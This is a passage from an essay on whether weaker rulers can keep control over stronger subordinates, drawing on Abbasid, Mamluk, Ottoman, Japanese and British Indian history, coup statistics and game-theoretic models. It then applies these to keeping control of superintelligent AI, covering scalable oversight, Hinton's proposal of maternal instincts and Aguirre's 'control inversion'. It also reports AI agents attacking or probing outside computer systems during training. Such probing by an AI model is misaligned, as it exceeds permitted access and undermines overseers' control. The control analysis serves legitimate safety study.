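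But the caliphs regained control from 870, when the new caliph's brother, al-Muwaffaq, restored order in alliance with a leading Turkish general. Caliphs commanded their armies again for several decades, then lost control a second time in 936, when the caliph handed the government to a general. The Buyids, a family of soldiers from northern Iran, took Baghdad in 945 and kept the caliph as a figurehead. In the twelfth century the caliphs raised an army of their own and ruled part of Iraq independently until the Mongols killed the last of them in 1258. The Abbasids thus regained control twice, which contradicts the second claim about power's premise that a weaker side never regains control after losing it.

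In Egypt the soldiers took the throne itself. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who came to power in 1240, bought large numbers of mamluks, elite soldiers who had begun as slaves. He died in 1249, and his heir, Turanshah, began to promote his own followers over them. The mamluks murdered Turanshah in May 1250. They then ruled Egypt for 267 years, until the Ottomans conquered it. Nearly fifty sultans reigned in that time, for an average of less than six years each. The mamluks were now the dominant group, but each sultan still depended on soldiers who could kill him.

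The Ottomans had soldiers of this kind too. The janissaries were a standing infantry that the sultans recruited first from prisoners of war and later from Christian boys taken from their families. In 1622 the janissaries deposed Osman II, who was planning to replace them, and he was dead within days. They deposed other sultans over the next two centuries, but each time another member of the same family took the throne. In 1826 Mahmud II turned his artillery on their barracks and destroyed the corps, and his family reigned until 1922.

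How long weaker rulers kept control in Rome and the Ottoman empire depends on whether we mean a single ruler, a dynasty or an office. A Roman emperor had about a one in six chance of dying violently in his first year, but the office of emperor outlasted the guard that made it so dangerous.

### Losing control but keeping the title

Among the Franks, who ruled most of what is now France and western Germany, the mayor of the palace ran the king's household. From 613 some mayors held office for life. In the 650s one of them, Grimoald, put his own son on a throne, and rival Franks captured and killed him. His nephew Pippin II was more careful. After he defeated a rival mayor at Tertry in 687, his family controlled the kings but left them their title. His son Charles Martel ruled without a king for his last four years. In 751, 64 years after the royal dynasty lost control at Tertry, Charles's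 son Pippin the Short sent the last king to a monastery and took the crown with the pope's approval.

Japan's emperors kept their title but lost power to the warriors who served them. The imperial court had used provincial warriors to put down rebellions since at least 940. In 1185 one of their leaders, Minamoto no Yoritomo, won a civil war, and in 1192 the court named him shogun, or supreme general. Shoguns or their deputies then governed Japan for most of the next 676 years. The emperors tried twice to regain control. Go-Toba, a retired emperor, raised an army in 1221, lost within weeks and died in exile. Go-Daigo overthrew the shogun's government in 1333, but one of his own generals drove him out of the capital three years later.

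Yoritomo's family soon lost control in the same way as the emperors. His wife's relatives, the Hōjō, ruled as regents for the shogun from the early thirteenth century, so neither the emperor nor the shogun who was supposed to rule for him had control. The last shogun fell in 1868 to an alliance that claimed to be restoring the emperor's rule, but a small group of former warriors who had led the revolt then made most of the decisions.

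If we measured control by how long rulers kept their titles, the Japanese emperors would be the most successful weak rulers in history. Treating a ruler's murder as a sign that he had already lost control can mislead in the opposite direction, since the guards killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil because he still had some control that they wanted to take. To date a loss of control, a historian has to find out who was making the decisions, and for most old regimes there is little evidence of that.

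### Subordinates who stayed under control

The East India Company was a London trading company that began to conquer India in the 1750s. By 1805 it had about 150,000 soldiers, and by the 1840s about 250,000, far more than the British army. Parliament nevertheless tightened its control over the company. In 1773 Parliament began to regulate the company's government of India. A 1784 law set up a board of ministers that could overrule the company's directors. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its trading rights in 1833, and in 1858 the state took over its territory and its army.

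The company's officers mutinied in 1766 and 1809, mostly over pay and privileges, but nobody tried to turn the army against the government in London. The case is less impressive than the number of soldiers suggests, because the company's army was much stronger than the British forces in India but had no way to threaten Britain itself. The directors lived in London, where the state could arrest them, and the navy controlled the sea between them and their army.

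In India the British faced a more serious version of the same problem, because most of their soldiers were Indian. In early 1857 they had more than 230,000 Indian soldiers and about 45,000 British ones. That May, Indian soldiers at Meerut killed some of their officers and marched to Delhi. Most of the Bengal army's infantry regiments revolted or were disarmed before they could. But the armies of Madras and Bombay stayed almost entirely loyal, and Sikh, Punjabi and Gurkha troops helped the British retake Delhi in September. The fighting lasted into 1859.

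A royal commission then recommended at most two Indian soldiers for each British one in Bengal, and three in Madras and Bombay. By the early 1860s the overall ratio was about two to one, and the British kept almost all the artillery. Even so, around 60,000 British soldiers controlled twice as many Indian soldiers in a country of more than 200 million people.

This arrangement lasted until 1947. During the Second World War the Indian army grew to more than two million men, too many to maintain the old ratios. In 1946 thousands of sailors in the Royal Indian Navy mutinied, and British leaders doubted that they could rely on Indian forces to put down a large revolt, which was one of several reasons they left. Control eventually passed to the stronger side, consistent with the second claim, but it went to Indian politicians through negotiation rather than to the soldiers who could have taken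 it.

India and Pakistan then divided the old army between them. Pakistan's generals seized power in 1958, 1977 and 1999, while India's never have. Both governments began with soldiers from the same regiments and with the same training, so we can't predict whether an army will remove its government just from knowing that it could.

### How often do modern armies take over?

The best evidence on modern armies comes from a list of coup attempts that the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne began in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and have kept up to date. It includes illegal and open attempts by the military or other insiders to remove a head of government. They count an attempt as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

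Their data contain about 490 coup attempts since 1950. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, 245 of these, or about half, had removed a leader by 2024. There have been more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year) since 1950, so a country's chance of a coup attempt has been about 4 per cent a year, and its chance of a successful coup about 2 per cent. At a constant 2 per cent, a government would have about a 36 per cent chance of going fifty years without losing power in a coup.

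That average combines very different periods. Coup attempts have become rarer since the late 1960s. Powell and Thyne counted almost three dozen in the decade up to 2010, or just under 2 per cent per country-year. But in 2016 Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful* noted that a growing share of attempts succeeded, so the danger of losing power fell less than the number of attempts. The decline has also been uneven. Since 2020, soldiers have taken power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, among other countries.

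Income matters even more. John Londregan and Keith Poole estimated in 1990 that coups were about 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest. Their data ended in 1982, but rich countries have had very few successful coups since then. Poverty may not be the direct cause, because coups also make countries poorer and poor countries have usually had less time to build stable governments.

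Civilian rule often returns after a coup. Barbara Geddes estimated in 1999 that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, compared with about fifteen for personal dictatorships and more than twenty for single-party regimes. If the army had a 2 per cent chance each year of taking power from civilians, and an 11 per cent chance each year of giving it up (an average of nine years of military rule), civilians would govern about 85 per cent of the time in the long run. This is only a rough guide, since many coups replace one general with another. But Geddes's figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the stronger side keeps control once it has taken it.

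### Which cases should we count?

Famous stories about palace guards have the same flaw as lists of conquests, because most of them are about guards who killed someone. To estimate the yearly risk of losing control, we also need to count the years in which rulers could have lost it but didn't, and those years leave fewer stories. For example, few people have heard of the Scholae, the horse guards who replaced the Praetorians and served Roman and Byzantine emperors for about 750 years. One of their commanders, Nikephoros Phokas, did seize the throne in 963.

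Gaps in the evidence also distort what we know about the Praetorians. *Companions in Toil*, in the London Review of Books, points out that the guard seems to be at the centre of events only in periods for which detailed histories survive. Few such histories survive for most of the second and third centuries, when the guard looks like an ordinary part of the government. It may have been quiet in those years, or its plots may have gone unrecorded.

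A fair test of whether rulers could control slave soldiers would count every ruler who employed them. Blaydes notes that states across the Islamic world adopted mamluk armies after the Abbasids introduced them in the ninth century. Some of those armies produced new rulers, as in Egypt, and others served the same dynasty for generations. Nobody seems to have published a complete count of how many did each.

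*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013), by Blaydes and Chaney, comes closest to comparing how long such rulers lasted. Monarchs in western Europe and the Islamic world reigned for similar lengths of time in the eighth century, but Christian kings later reigned much longer than Muslim sultans. Blaydes and Chaney think this was partly because European kings had to raise their armies through local lords, who could bargain with them, while sultans relied on imported slave soldiers. If they are right, having to share power made kings safer. But the regions also differed in other ways, such as succession. In much of Europe the eldest son came to inherit the crown automatically, whereas many Muslim dynasties had several princes with a claim, any of whom the soldiers could support.

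One country's long record without a coup is weak evidence that its risk is very low. The United States has gone 237 years without one, but even with a 1.3 per cent chance of a coup each year, it would have had about one chance in twenty of lasting that long. We therefore can't confidently put the yearly risk below 1.3 per cent from the American record alone. Combining countries gives a better estimate. The United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and twelve rich democracies in northern and central Europe have together gone about 1,200 country-years since 1950 without a successful coup, which by the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about a quarter of a per cent a year. This is too optimistic as a general estimate, because it is easy to pick out stable countries in hindsight.

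### What would lasting "indefinitely" require?

An arrangement with a constant 1 per cent chance of ending each year has only about a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, the constant yearly risk would have to be about 0.01 per cent, less than a hundredth of the limit we can infer from the American record.

If the hazard falls as the arrangement ages, its prospects depend on how fast it falls. Suppose the hazard in year *n* is 1/*n*, and call the first year *n* = 2, because a hazard of 1/1 would end the arrangement at once. The chance of surviving up to year *N* is

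(1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × ((*N* − 1)/*N*) = 1/*N*

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The arrangement becomes safer every year, but its chance of survival still shrinks towards zero.

If the hazard is instead 1/*n*², each factor is 1 − 1/*n*², which equals (*n* − 1)(*n* + 1)/*n*², and nearly everything cancels again. The chance of surviving up to year *N* is (*N* + 1)/(2*N*), which falls towards one half but never below it, so half of all such arrangements would last for ever.

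| Yearly hazard | Survive 10 years | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Last for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1/*n* | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1/*n*² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |

Early failures are a poor guide to survival over the very long run. An arrangement whose risk of failing in year *n* falls as 1/*n* is much less likely to survive the first century than one with a constant 1 per cent yearly risk, but it is more likely to last a thousand years.

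A hazard that falls for a while and then levels off above zero still ends every arrangement eventually, just as a constant one does.

### Do rulers and regimes become safer with age?

Individual rulers usually become more secure the longer they rule, at least at first. Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle found in *Of Time and Power* (1991) that the longer modern leaders had held office, the less likely they were to lose it. The risk to Saleh's emperors also fell early in their reigns. *Efficiency of Exponentiality Tests Based on a Special Property of Exponential Distribution* (2016) found that the lengths of 76 emperors' reigns did not fit a constant hazard, meaning that the risk of a reign ending stays the same however long it has lasted. For the 53 reigns from the year 96 onwards, however, a constant hazard fitted in more of the tests.

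The curve that Ramos and colleagues fitted has the 1/*n* form for the first thirteen years. Among the emperors they treat as at risk, the yearly hazard is about 0.38 divided by the number of years in power, so nearly a quarter of those left are gone each time that number doubles. If such a hazard applied to an arrangement that did not depend on one person's lifespan, the arrangement would eventually end. But thirteen years is far too short a period to show how a hazard would change over centuries.

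A falling average risk can also be misleading, because the most fragile regimes tend to fall first. Suppose half of all regimes have a constant 10 per cent risk of falling each year and the other half a constant 1 per cent risk. The average risk in the first year is 5.5 per cent. After thirty years nearly all the fragile regimes have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 1.5 per cent. No regime has become safer, and the average will never fall below 1 per cent. To show that age itself makes a regime safer, a researcher would have to separate the effect of fragile regimes dropping out from any fall in the risk to individual regimes.

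A ruler's risk of being killed can fall over the centuries as well as with the ruler's age. *Killing Kings* (Eisner, 2011) examined 1,513 European monarchs who ruled between 600 and 1800. About 15 per cent were murdered, a rate of 1 per cent for each year of rule, and the rate fell significantly over the centuries. According to the University of Cambridge, Eisner suggests that stronger laws of succession made murder less useful and that belief in the divine right of kings made it harder to justify. The most common type of killing in the study was by someone who wanted the throne. These rivals may not have been stronger subordinates, so the decline is only indirect evidence about weaker rulers.

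Regimes and states do not become more secure early on, as individual rulers do. Samuel Arbesman found in 2011 that the lifespans of 41 ancient empires, which averaged about 220 years, fitted a constant risk of collapse. Marten Scheffer and colleagues found in 2023 that the risk for several hundred pre-modern states rose during roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off, so a state would eventually collapse under either pattern.

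Many of those empires were stronger than the peoples they ruled, yet given the average lifespan Arbesman found, an empire has only about a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. The Mamluks were the strongest force in Egypt but still lost the country to a foreign army. Military regimes, in which the armed side rules directly, have been shorter-lived than the other dictatorships Geddes studied. Nobody has yet assembled the data to compare the rate at which weaker rulers lose control with the rate for similar rulers who are stronger than their subordinates.

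## What lets a weaker side stay in charge?

Strength alone can't explain why Pakistan's army has overthrown governments and India's has not. Several things can keep a stronger party obedient, and each fails under different conditions.

### When each obeys because the others do

An army is stronger than its ruler only if enough of it acts together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated resistance to a ruler as a coordination problem. In a simple version of his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups, A and B. Each group has 8, and the ruler tries to take 3 from each. A group can accept the loss or spend 1 to challenge him. If both challenge, he falls and they keep the 3. If only one does, he stays in power and takes 3 from each, and the challenger also loses the 1 it spent. The table gives A's payoff, then B's.

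| | B accepts | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 5, 5 | 5, 4 |
| **A challenges** | 4, 5 | 7, 7 |

If each group expects the other to challenge, both do and end up with 7, but if each expects the other to accept, both accept and end up with 5. People may therefore obey a ruler whom none of them wants because each expects the rest to obey, which is one answer to Hume's puzzle of how the few govern the many.

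With these payoffs, A should challenge if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to join in. The ruler can raise that threshold by punishing failure. If a lone challenger ends up with −5 instead of 4, A has to be more than 83 per cent sure that B will join. If ten groups all have to act, and they decide independently, A needs each of the other nine to be about 98 per cent likely to join.

The ruler can also share what he takes. Suppose he takes 3 from A alone and gives 1 of it to B. B then has 9, but would have only 7 after joining A in a challenge. B may still join if it expects to be the victim in other years. If the ruler targets each group half the time, each averages 7 a year, while a pact that deters him leaves each with 8. B gives up 2 once by joining. If it values each year's payoff at 0.9 times the previous year's, an extra 1 a year from next year is worth 9 today, so the pact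 is worth keeping. But if the ruler always targets A, B does better to accept 9 every year.

Such a pact requires the groups to agree on what counts as an offence, and Weingast argues that a constitution can settle this. He applied the idea to England, where Charles II had moved against the Whigs with Tory support. When James II turned on the Tories as well, leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade in 1688, and the next year Parliament put in writing what no king could do. Public limits can also make a ruler safer, because the groups have no signal to act against one who keeps to them.

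The economists Cason and Mui tested a game like this in the laboratory in 2007. Leaders left the other players alone in only 7 per cent of cases when those players could not communicate, and in 25 to 37 per cent when they could exchange non-binding messages. If players were purely self-interested, messages should make no difference, since a player who shares in the spoils has no reason to help the victim. In a later experiment, *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2014), they found that repeating the game did little to deter leaders unless the other players could also communicate. Rulers who make their officers communicate through headquarters, or who spread units far apart, are therefore restricting the kind of communication that helps people resist.

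A public event can change everyone's expectations at once. On 21 December 1989 a crowd in Bucharest began to boo the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu during a speech on live television. The next day the army changed sides and he fled. In Spain, television helped stop a coup in 1981, after officers had seized parliament and put tanks on the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders, then appeared on television in uniform and told the army to defend the constitution. He had almost no troops of his own, but each commander now had reason to think that the others would stay loyal, and the coup collapsed within a day.

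Obedience of this kind is hard to rebuild after it has failed once. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, a student project, found that a country's predicted risk was about 10 percentage points higher if it had had a coup in the past five years. Part of that difference must reflect whatever caused the earlier coup, but officers also learn from a recent success that others will follow them.

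### Setting armed bodies against each other

Many rulers build presidential guards, militarised police or militias that don't answer to the army's commanders. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. It might make coups harder to plot, since the heads of separate forces rarely meet. It might also give one force a reason to resist another's coup, because the new rulers would probably disband it.

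In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), De Bruin found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, mainly for the second reason. Her later book, which she summarised in *6+1 Questions* (2021), uses records of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. Unlike many earlier studies, it includes rulers who fell as well as those who survived.

The same research found that counterbalancing does not deter coup attempts. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, the risk of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana built up a presidential guard that received better treatment than the army, and in 1966 the army and police overthrew him while he was abroad. The type of force seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services were associated with more attempts, but despite the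 Ghanaian case, De Bruin found no significant link for presidential guards or militarised police.

Since 1950, a country's average yearly risk has been about 4 per cent for a coup attempt and 2 per cent for a successful coup. If a country with that risk creates a new armed guard that halves the success rate but doubles the number of attempts, the ruler is no safer, and the country has three times as many failed coups. Some of those may become civil wars, and De Bruin found that an armed counterweight makes this more likely. In the Dominican Republic, a coup in 1963 was bloodless, but one in 1965 split the armed forces and started a war.

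She acknowledged that she could not rule out that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup, which would also explain the extra attempts. Other researchers disagree about the overall effect. The economist Jerg Gutmann wrote that his own work had given him little confidence that counterbalancing prevents coups. Jonathan Powell, one of the two compilers of the list of coup attempts since 1950, concluded in his dissertation that coup-proofing does prevent them. But he found that authoritarian rulers who did a lot of it while facing a high risk of a coup were more likely to face an insurgency. Coup-proofing is a broader category than counterbalancing, which may account for some of the disagreement.

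A ruler who creates a new force is most vulnerable while it is still weak. The janissaries revolted against Osman II when they heard of his plan to replace them. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) builds on evidence that the timing of such measures is essential. A failed coup can give a ruler the chance to act, because the plotters have revealed themselves and the rest of the army is on the defensive. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, purged the armed forces after the coup attempt of 2016.

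Dividing the armed forces protects a ruler only as long as they don't unite. The British kept India in 1857 largely because two of their three Indian armies did not join the rebellion. A second force strong enough to stop the army may also be strong enough to replace the ruler, a problem Roman emperors had with the Praetorian Guard.

### Pay and outside threats

An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to seize it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and the usual inference is that a dangerous neighbour makes it worse, because the ruler needs a bigger army. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this inference leaves out the fact that officers who overthrow the government inherit its enemies.

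Their model has a ruler, a general and an outside threat of strength *T*. The general's army has strength *s*, which is his competence multiplied by the resources the ruler gives him, and the ruler's own guards have strength 1. A coup succeeds with probability *s*/(*s* + 1), which is Tullock's formula with a decisiveness of 1. The army then has to face the outside threat, and wins with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth *b*, and attempting a coup costs him *c*. He expects

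- *b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*) if he stays loyal
- *s*/(*s* + 1) × *s*/(*s* + *T*) − *c* if he rebels.

Rearranging these shows that he stays loyal when

*T* ≥ (*s*/*c*) × [*s*/(*s* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)]

McMahon and Slantchev illustrate the model with *b* = 0.25, *c* = 0.3, an army of strength 4, and threats of 1 and 4. Against the small threat, the general expects 0.20 from loyalty and 0.34 from a coup, so he rebels. Against the large threat, he expects 0.125 from loyalty and 0.10 from a coup, so he stays loyal. The large threat makes both options worth less, but the loss from staging a coup stays the same, and he would take that loss for a prize he might not keep for long.

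A ruler who knows the size of the threat can avoid a coup. If the threat is large, she can safely give the general the army of strength 4 that the war requires. If it is small, the best army would have a strength of 3, but she gives him about 2.2, the most that keeps him loyal, and accepts a slightly higher risk of defeat. Coups happen in the model only when the general knows more about the threat than she does. The table gives her chance of keeping power when she must choose the army's strength without knowing the size of the threat.

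| | Threat is 1 | Threat is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Army of 2.2** | 69% | 35% |
| **Army of 4** | 4% (the general rebels) | 50% |

Leaving aside the cost of the soldiers, a ruler should choose the larger army only if she is more than about 80 per cent sure that the threat is large. If she is wrong, she will have a strong army and no enemy to keep it busy.

The model predicts that coups will be rarest in wartime, when nobody can doubt the threat, and most common after a long peace. McMahon and Slantchev cite Piplani and Talmadge's finding that coups are less likely during wars, and a similar finding by Arbatli and Arbatli about international crises. Both results have other possible explanations, such as officers at the front having little opportunity to plot. The argument depends most on how far rulers and generals disagree about threats, which nobody has directly measured.

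Some armies still rebel during a war. In March 2012, Malian soldiers overthrew the president because they were angry at how the government was handling a rebellion in the north. Within about two weeks, the northern rebels had taken all three of the region's main cities.

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, notes that an army can also be disloyal by standing aside while somebody else removes the ruler. Competent armies often survive a change of regime, so they may have little reason to save the old one. He argues that a competent army is loyal only when the whole elite is threatened, for example by a revolutionary movement that would destroy the officers too. De Bruin observed in an interview (Hamilton College, *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*) that the regimes that lost their armies' support during the Arab Spring of 2011 fell.

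Pay can keep the general loyal by raising *b*, the value of his position to him. If *b* were 0.45 instead of 0.25, he would stay loyal with an army of 4 even against the small threat. Benefits other than money can also raise *b*. Under apartheid, South Africa allowed only white soldiers to fight, and they stood to lose their privileges if the system fell. But the ruler has to continue providing whatever keeps the general loyal, and he has to believe her promise to do so.

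### Needing what the controller supplies

A stronger party may obey because it needs something that only the weaker one can provide. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) describes how successful autocrats make local leaders depend on them in this way. They promote favoured supporters by giving them privileged connections in the state, so a local leader who breaks with the centre loses much of what made him powerful.

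Imperial China had a strict version of this arrangement. Officials owed their rank to examinations held in the emperor's name, could not serve in their home provinces, and usually changed posts after a few years. The system weakened in the 1850s, when the Taiping rebellion overwhelmed the regular army and the court let officials such as Zeng Guofan raise troops in their own provinces and pay them from local taxes. Zeng disbanded most of his army after he won in 1864, although he might have been able to challenge the throne. Other provincial armies survived, and in 1911 most of the provinces south of the Great Wall declared independence from the dynasty.

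Locks can create dependence too. From the early 1960s the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with devices that prevent detonation without a code. The troops guarding a weapon could easily overpower a visiting official, but they depended on officials for the code needed to use it. People with enough time and expertise might get round such a lock, so it mainly delays them.

The cost of a substitute limits this kind of leverage. Suppose the stronger side could replace the controller's services for a single payment of 20. If it again values each year at 0.9 of the one before, a charge of 2 a year for ever is also worth 20, so the controller can't charge more than 2 a year without making replacement worthwhile. If a cheaper method cuts the price of a substitute to 5, the most the controller can safely charge falls to 0.5 a year. American farm horses faced the same problem when farmers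 could replace them with tractors.

### Legal and actual power

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish two kinds of political power in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). Legal power, such as a king's right to appoint ministers or a citizen's right to vote, comes from institutions. Actual power comes from weapons, money or numbers, and a large group has it only when its members can act together. If only an elite can vote, its control is therefore weaker in years when the majority can organise.

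The elite could try to buy off the majority by promising to share more of its wealth. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this often fails, because the elite has no reason to keep its word once the threat of revolt has passed. Giving the majority the vote makes the promise credible, because the majority then has legal power even in years when it could not organise a revolt.

Suppose the majority gets 2 a year now and would get 4 if the elite shared as much as it could. A revolution would destroy some wealth and leave the majority with 3 a year, which is worth 30 in total if each year again counts for 0.9 of the one before. The majority can organise in only one year out of five, and this is one of them. The elite can hand over 4 now, but in later years it will do so only when the majority can organise again, so the majority can expect an average of 2.4 in each later year. This is worth 4 + 9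 × 2.4, or 25.6, which is less than 30, so the majority does better to revolt. If votes would secure it 3.5 every year, worth 35, the majority has no reason to revolt.

If the majority could organise every other year, the elite's promise would be worth 31 and the elite could keep the vote to itself. A frequent threat can therefore make voting reform less likely. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps to explain why the German government, which faced an unusually strong labour movement, introduced social insurance in the 1880s without giving up power to parliament.

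Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014) that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to widen the franchise after revolutionary events in other countries. This fits the theory, since such events would make a revolution at home look more likely. In 2004, Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico proposed a motive other than fear, arguing that much of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate because it would make politicians spend on sanitation and other public services instead of on favours.

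An elite that widens the franchise gives up some control to reduce a mismatch between power and benefits, much as the satisfied side in Robert Powell's model does when it hands over land. The elite may lose less than it fears. British landowners, for example, still dominated Parliament for decades after the Reform Act of 1832.

Rulers who depend on a few powerful supporters face a similar commitment problem. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) starts from a leader's temptation to deny costly debts to the people who put him in power. Supporters who foresee this won't fight hard for him. He can recruit them more easily if they belong to a council or court where they would learn if he cheated one of them and could then remove him together. Keeping subordinates from talking to each other prevents some revolts, but in Myerson's model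 it also means that none of them trust the ruler.

Legal power gives little protection when nobody with actual power will uphold it. Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, and federal troops helped to protect it. After the last of those troops stopped supporting Republican governments there in 1877, white Democrats took control by fraud and violence, then changed the states' constitutions. The federal constitutional amendment that guaranteed black men's right to vote had not changed, but the number of registered black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

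In *Constitution or Conflict?*, Grossman (2002) says one condition for a constitution to enforce itself is that no party considers a dispute too important relative to what it would lose in a civil conflict. Most election losers accept defeat because they can live under the winner and try again. In 1860 and 1861, eleven American states refused to accept an election they thought endangered slavery, and went to war.

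### When the stronger side cares

A newborn baby can't feed itself, and its parents are stronger in every respect, yet they get up several times a night because it cries. Geoffrey Hinton has offered this relationship as a model for people and AI. The usual biological explanation for parental care is that parents who cared for their young left more descendants, so the behavior evolved.

Robert Trivers showed in *Parent–Offspring Conflict* (1974) that two sides' interests can differ even when one cares for the other. A mother is equally related to all her children, but a child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full brother or sister. If an extra month of milk benefits the child by *B* and harms its future siblings by *C*, natural selection favours mothers who stop once *B* falls below *C* and children who demand milk until *B* falls below half of *C*. If the month would raise this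 child's chance of survival by 6 percentage points and lower a later sibling's by 8, the mother gains by weaning the child, while the child gains by resisting.

The child can't win such a dispute by force, as Trivers noted, but only the child knows how hungry or ill it is. Its parents therefore have to respond to its signals, which it can exaggerate. Cuckoos exploit the same weakness in unrelated birds. Nick Davies and two colleagues found in 1998 that a single cuckoo chick makes a begging call like that of a whole brood of reed warblers, which induces its foster parents to bring enough food for it.

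David Haig extended the argument to pregnancy in *Genetic Conflicts in Human Pregnancy* (1993). The fetus is the weaker party, but it can influence the mother because it has access to her body. The placenta, which grows mostly from the fetus's cells, releases hormones into her blood. One of them makes her less sensitive to insulin, so sugar stays in her blood longer and more of it reaches the fetus. She responds by producing more insulin. Some pregnancies have gone normally without the placental hormone, which makes sense if the two sides' efforts largely cancel out. The drop in insulin sensitivity may also be partly cooperative, since the mother has an interest in feeding the fetus too.

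Care can stop when it becomes too great a burden. In the early 1830s French parents, most of them poor, abandoned around 30,000 babies a year to foundling hospitals, where a large proportion died. Trivers's argument would lead us to expect something like this when keeping one child endangers the others.

A baby can influence its parents, for example by waking them at night, but even parents who love it decide where it lives, what it eats and who may hold it. Care can therefore explain why a weak party does well under a strong one's dominance. For the weak party to stay in charge, the stronger one would also have to want it to make the decisions, including bad ones, and most parents do not want that for a baby.

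### A wider gap, or a single agent

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the outside threat needed to keep a general loyal grows with his army. The threat must be about 3.3 for an army of strength 4, about 57 for one of strength 40, and about 597 for one of strength 400. So outside enemies can't restrain a party that has become much stronger than all of them.

Pay can work across any gap in strength, but it probably has to be very high when the gap is large. If *b* + *c* is at least 1, the general stays loyal however strong he is, because ruling, minus the cost of a coup, is worth no more to him than his present position. This is Robert Powell's condition for a satisfied state when victory is certain. But a party that has become overwhelmingly strong can probably seize control at little cost, so *c* shrinks and *b* has to approach 1. The controller then has to hand over almost all the value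 of control, and may end up with little more than a title, like the Japanese emperors.

The stronger side depends less on the weaker as the gap between them widens if its new abilities let it make what it used to need. Growing from one division to ten doesn't help an army guess a launch code, but if it learns to build its own weapons, it no longer needs the code.

Coordination problems do not depend on the gap in strength in the same way. The two groups in Weingast's model already outweigh the ruler, and even if they were ten times as strong, neither would know what the other will do. But if one agent decides for both groups, it simply chooses the outcome that gives each of them 7. Counterbalancing also fails when one agent decides for all of the strong, unless the controller can find a separate force of similar strength. In that case, a constitution also fails if it relies on some of the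 strong to punish others for breaking it, as the law protecting black voters relied on federal troops.

Pay, dependence and care can all keep the weaker side in charge when the stronger side is a single agent. A lone general may obey because he is content with his position or needs a code, and a single mother may care for her baby out of love. In human families, grandparents, neighbours or the state may take over when a parent stops caring, but a baby with only one possible carer has nobody else to look after it if that carer loses interest.

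## Could people keep control of AI systems far stronger than themselves?

A superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than people at almost every task. If people directed one, they would be weaker relative to what they controlled than any emperor or sultan ever was. When some of the writers below describe what such a system would want, they mean only that it would reliably act as if pursuing a goal, whether or not it felt anything.

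Existing AI systems offer only limited evidence, because none is far stronger than humanity. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) that weaker AI models became worse at overseeing stronger ones as the gap in ability grew. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused training of its latest models after its agents had attacked or probed outside computer systems, according to Axios in August and the Associated Press in September. The company could still decide whether its systems ran, but that doesn't show whether anyone could stop a much stronger one.

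### A mother and her baby

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that a baby controlling its mother is the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. According to CNN, he proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that they would keep protecting people after becoming stronger. He admitted he didn't know how to do this.

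The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called Hinton's idea the wrong way to frame the problem, and said that AI should preserve people's dignity and their ability to act for themselves. Emmett Shear, briefly chief executive of OpenAI, preferred to aim for a cooperative relationship between people and AI. Yann LeCun replied that Hinton was proposing a simpler version of LeCun's own plan, which is to build AI that can only pursue the objectives people give it, within fixed limits that include empathy and submission to people.

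A baby is not the only creature that can influence a more intelligent one. A liver fluke larva steers an ant, which has a much more complex nervous system. A mother's care keeps her baby safe but doesn't put the baby in charge. Care has one great advantage over pay or threats, because it need not weaken as the gap in strength grows. But parental care evolved, and developers would have to produce the same result in AI systems by training.

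### The slow chief executive

The physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, thinks people would lose control even of an AI that shared their goals. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he defines meaningful control as the ability to understand an AI, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

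He asks us to imagine a chief executive whose company runs 50 times faster than she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff work for 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. If they need her approval for 100 decisions in each of their days, she faces 5,000 in each of hers. In an eight-hour working day, she can give each one less than six seconds. The ratio may be too low, since Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, suggests that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people.

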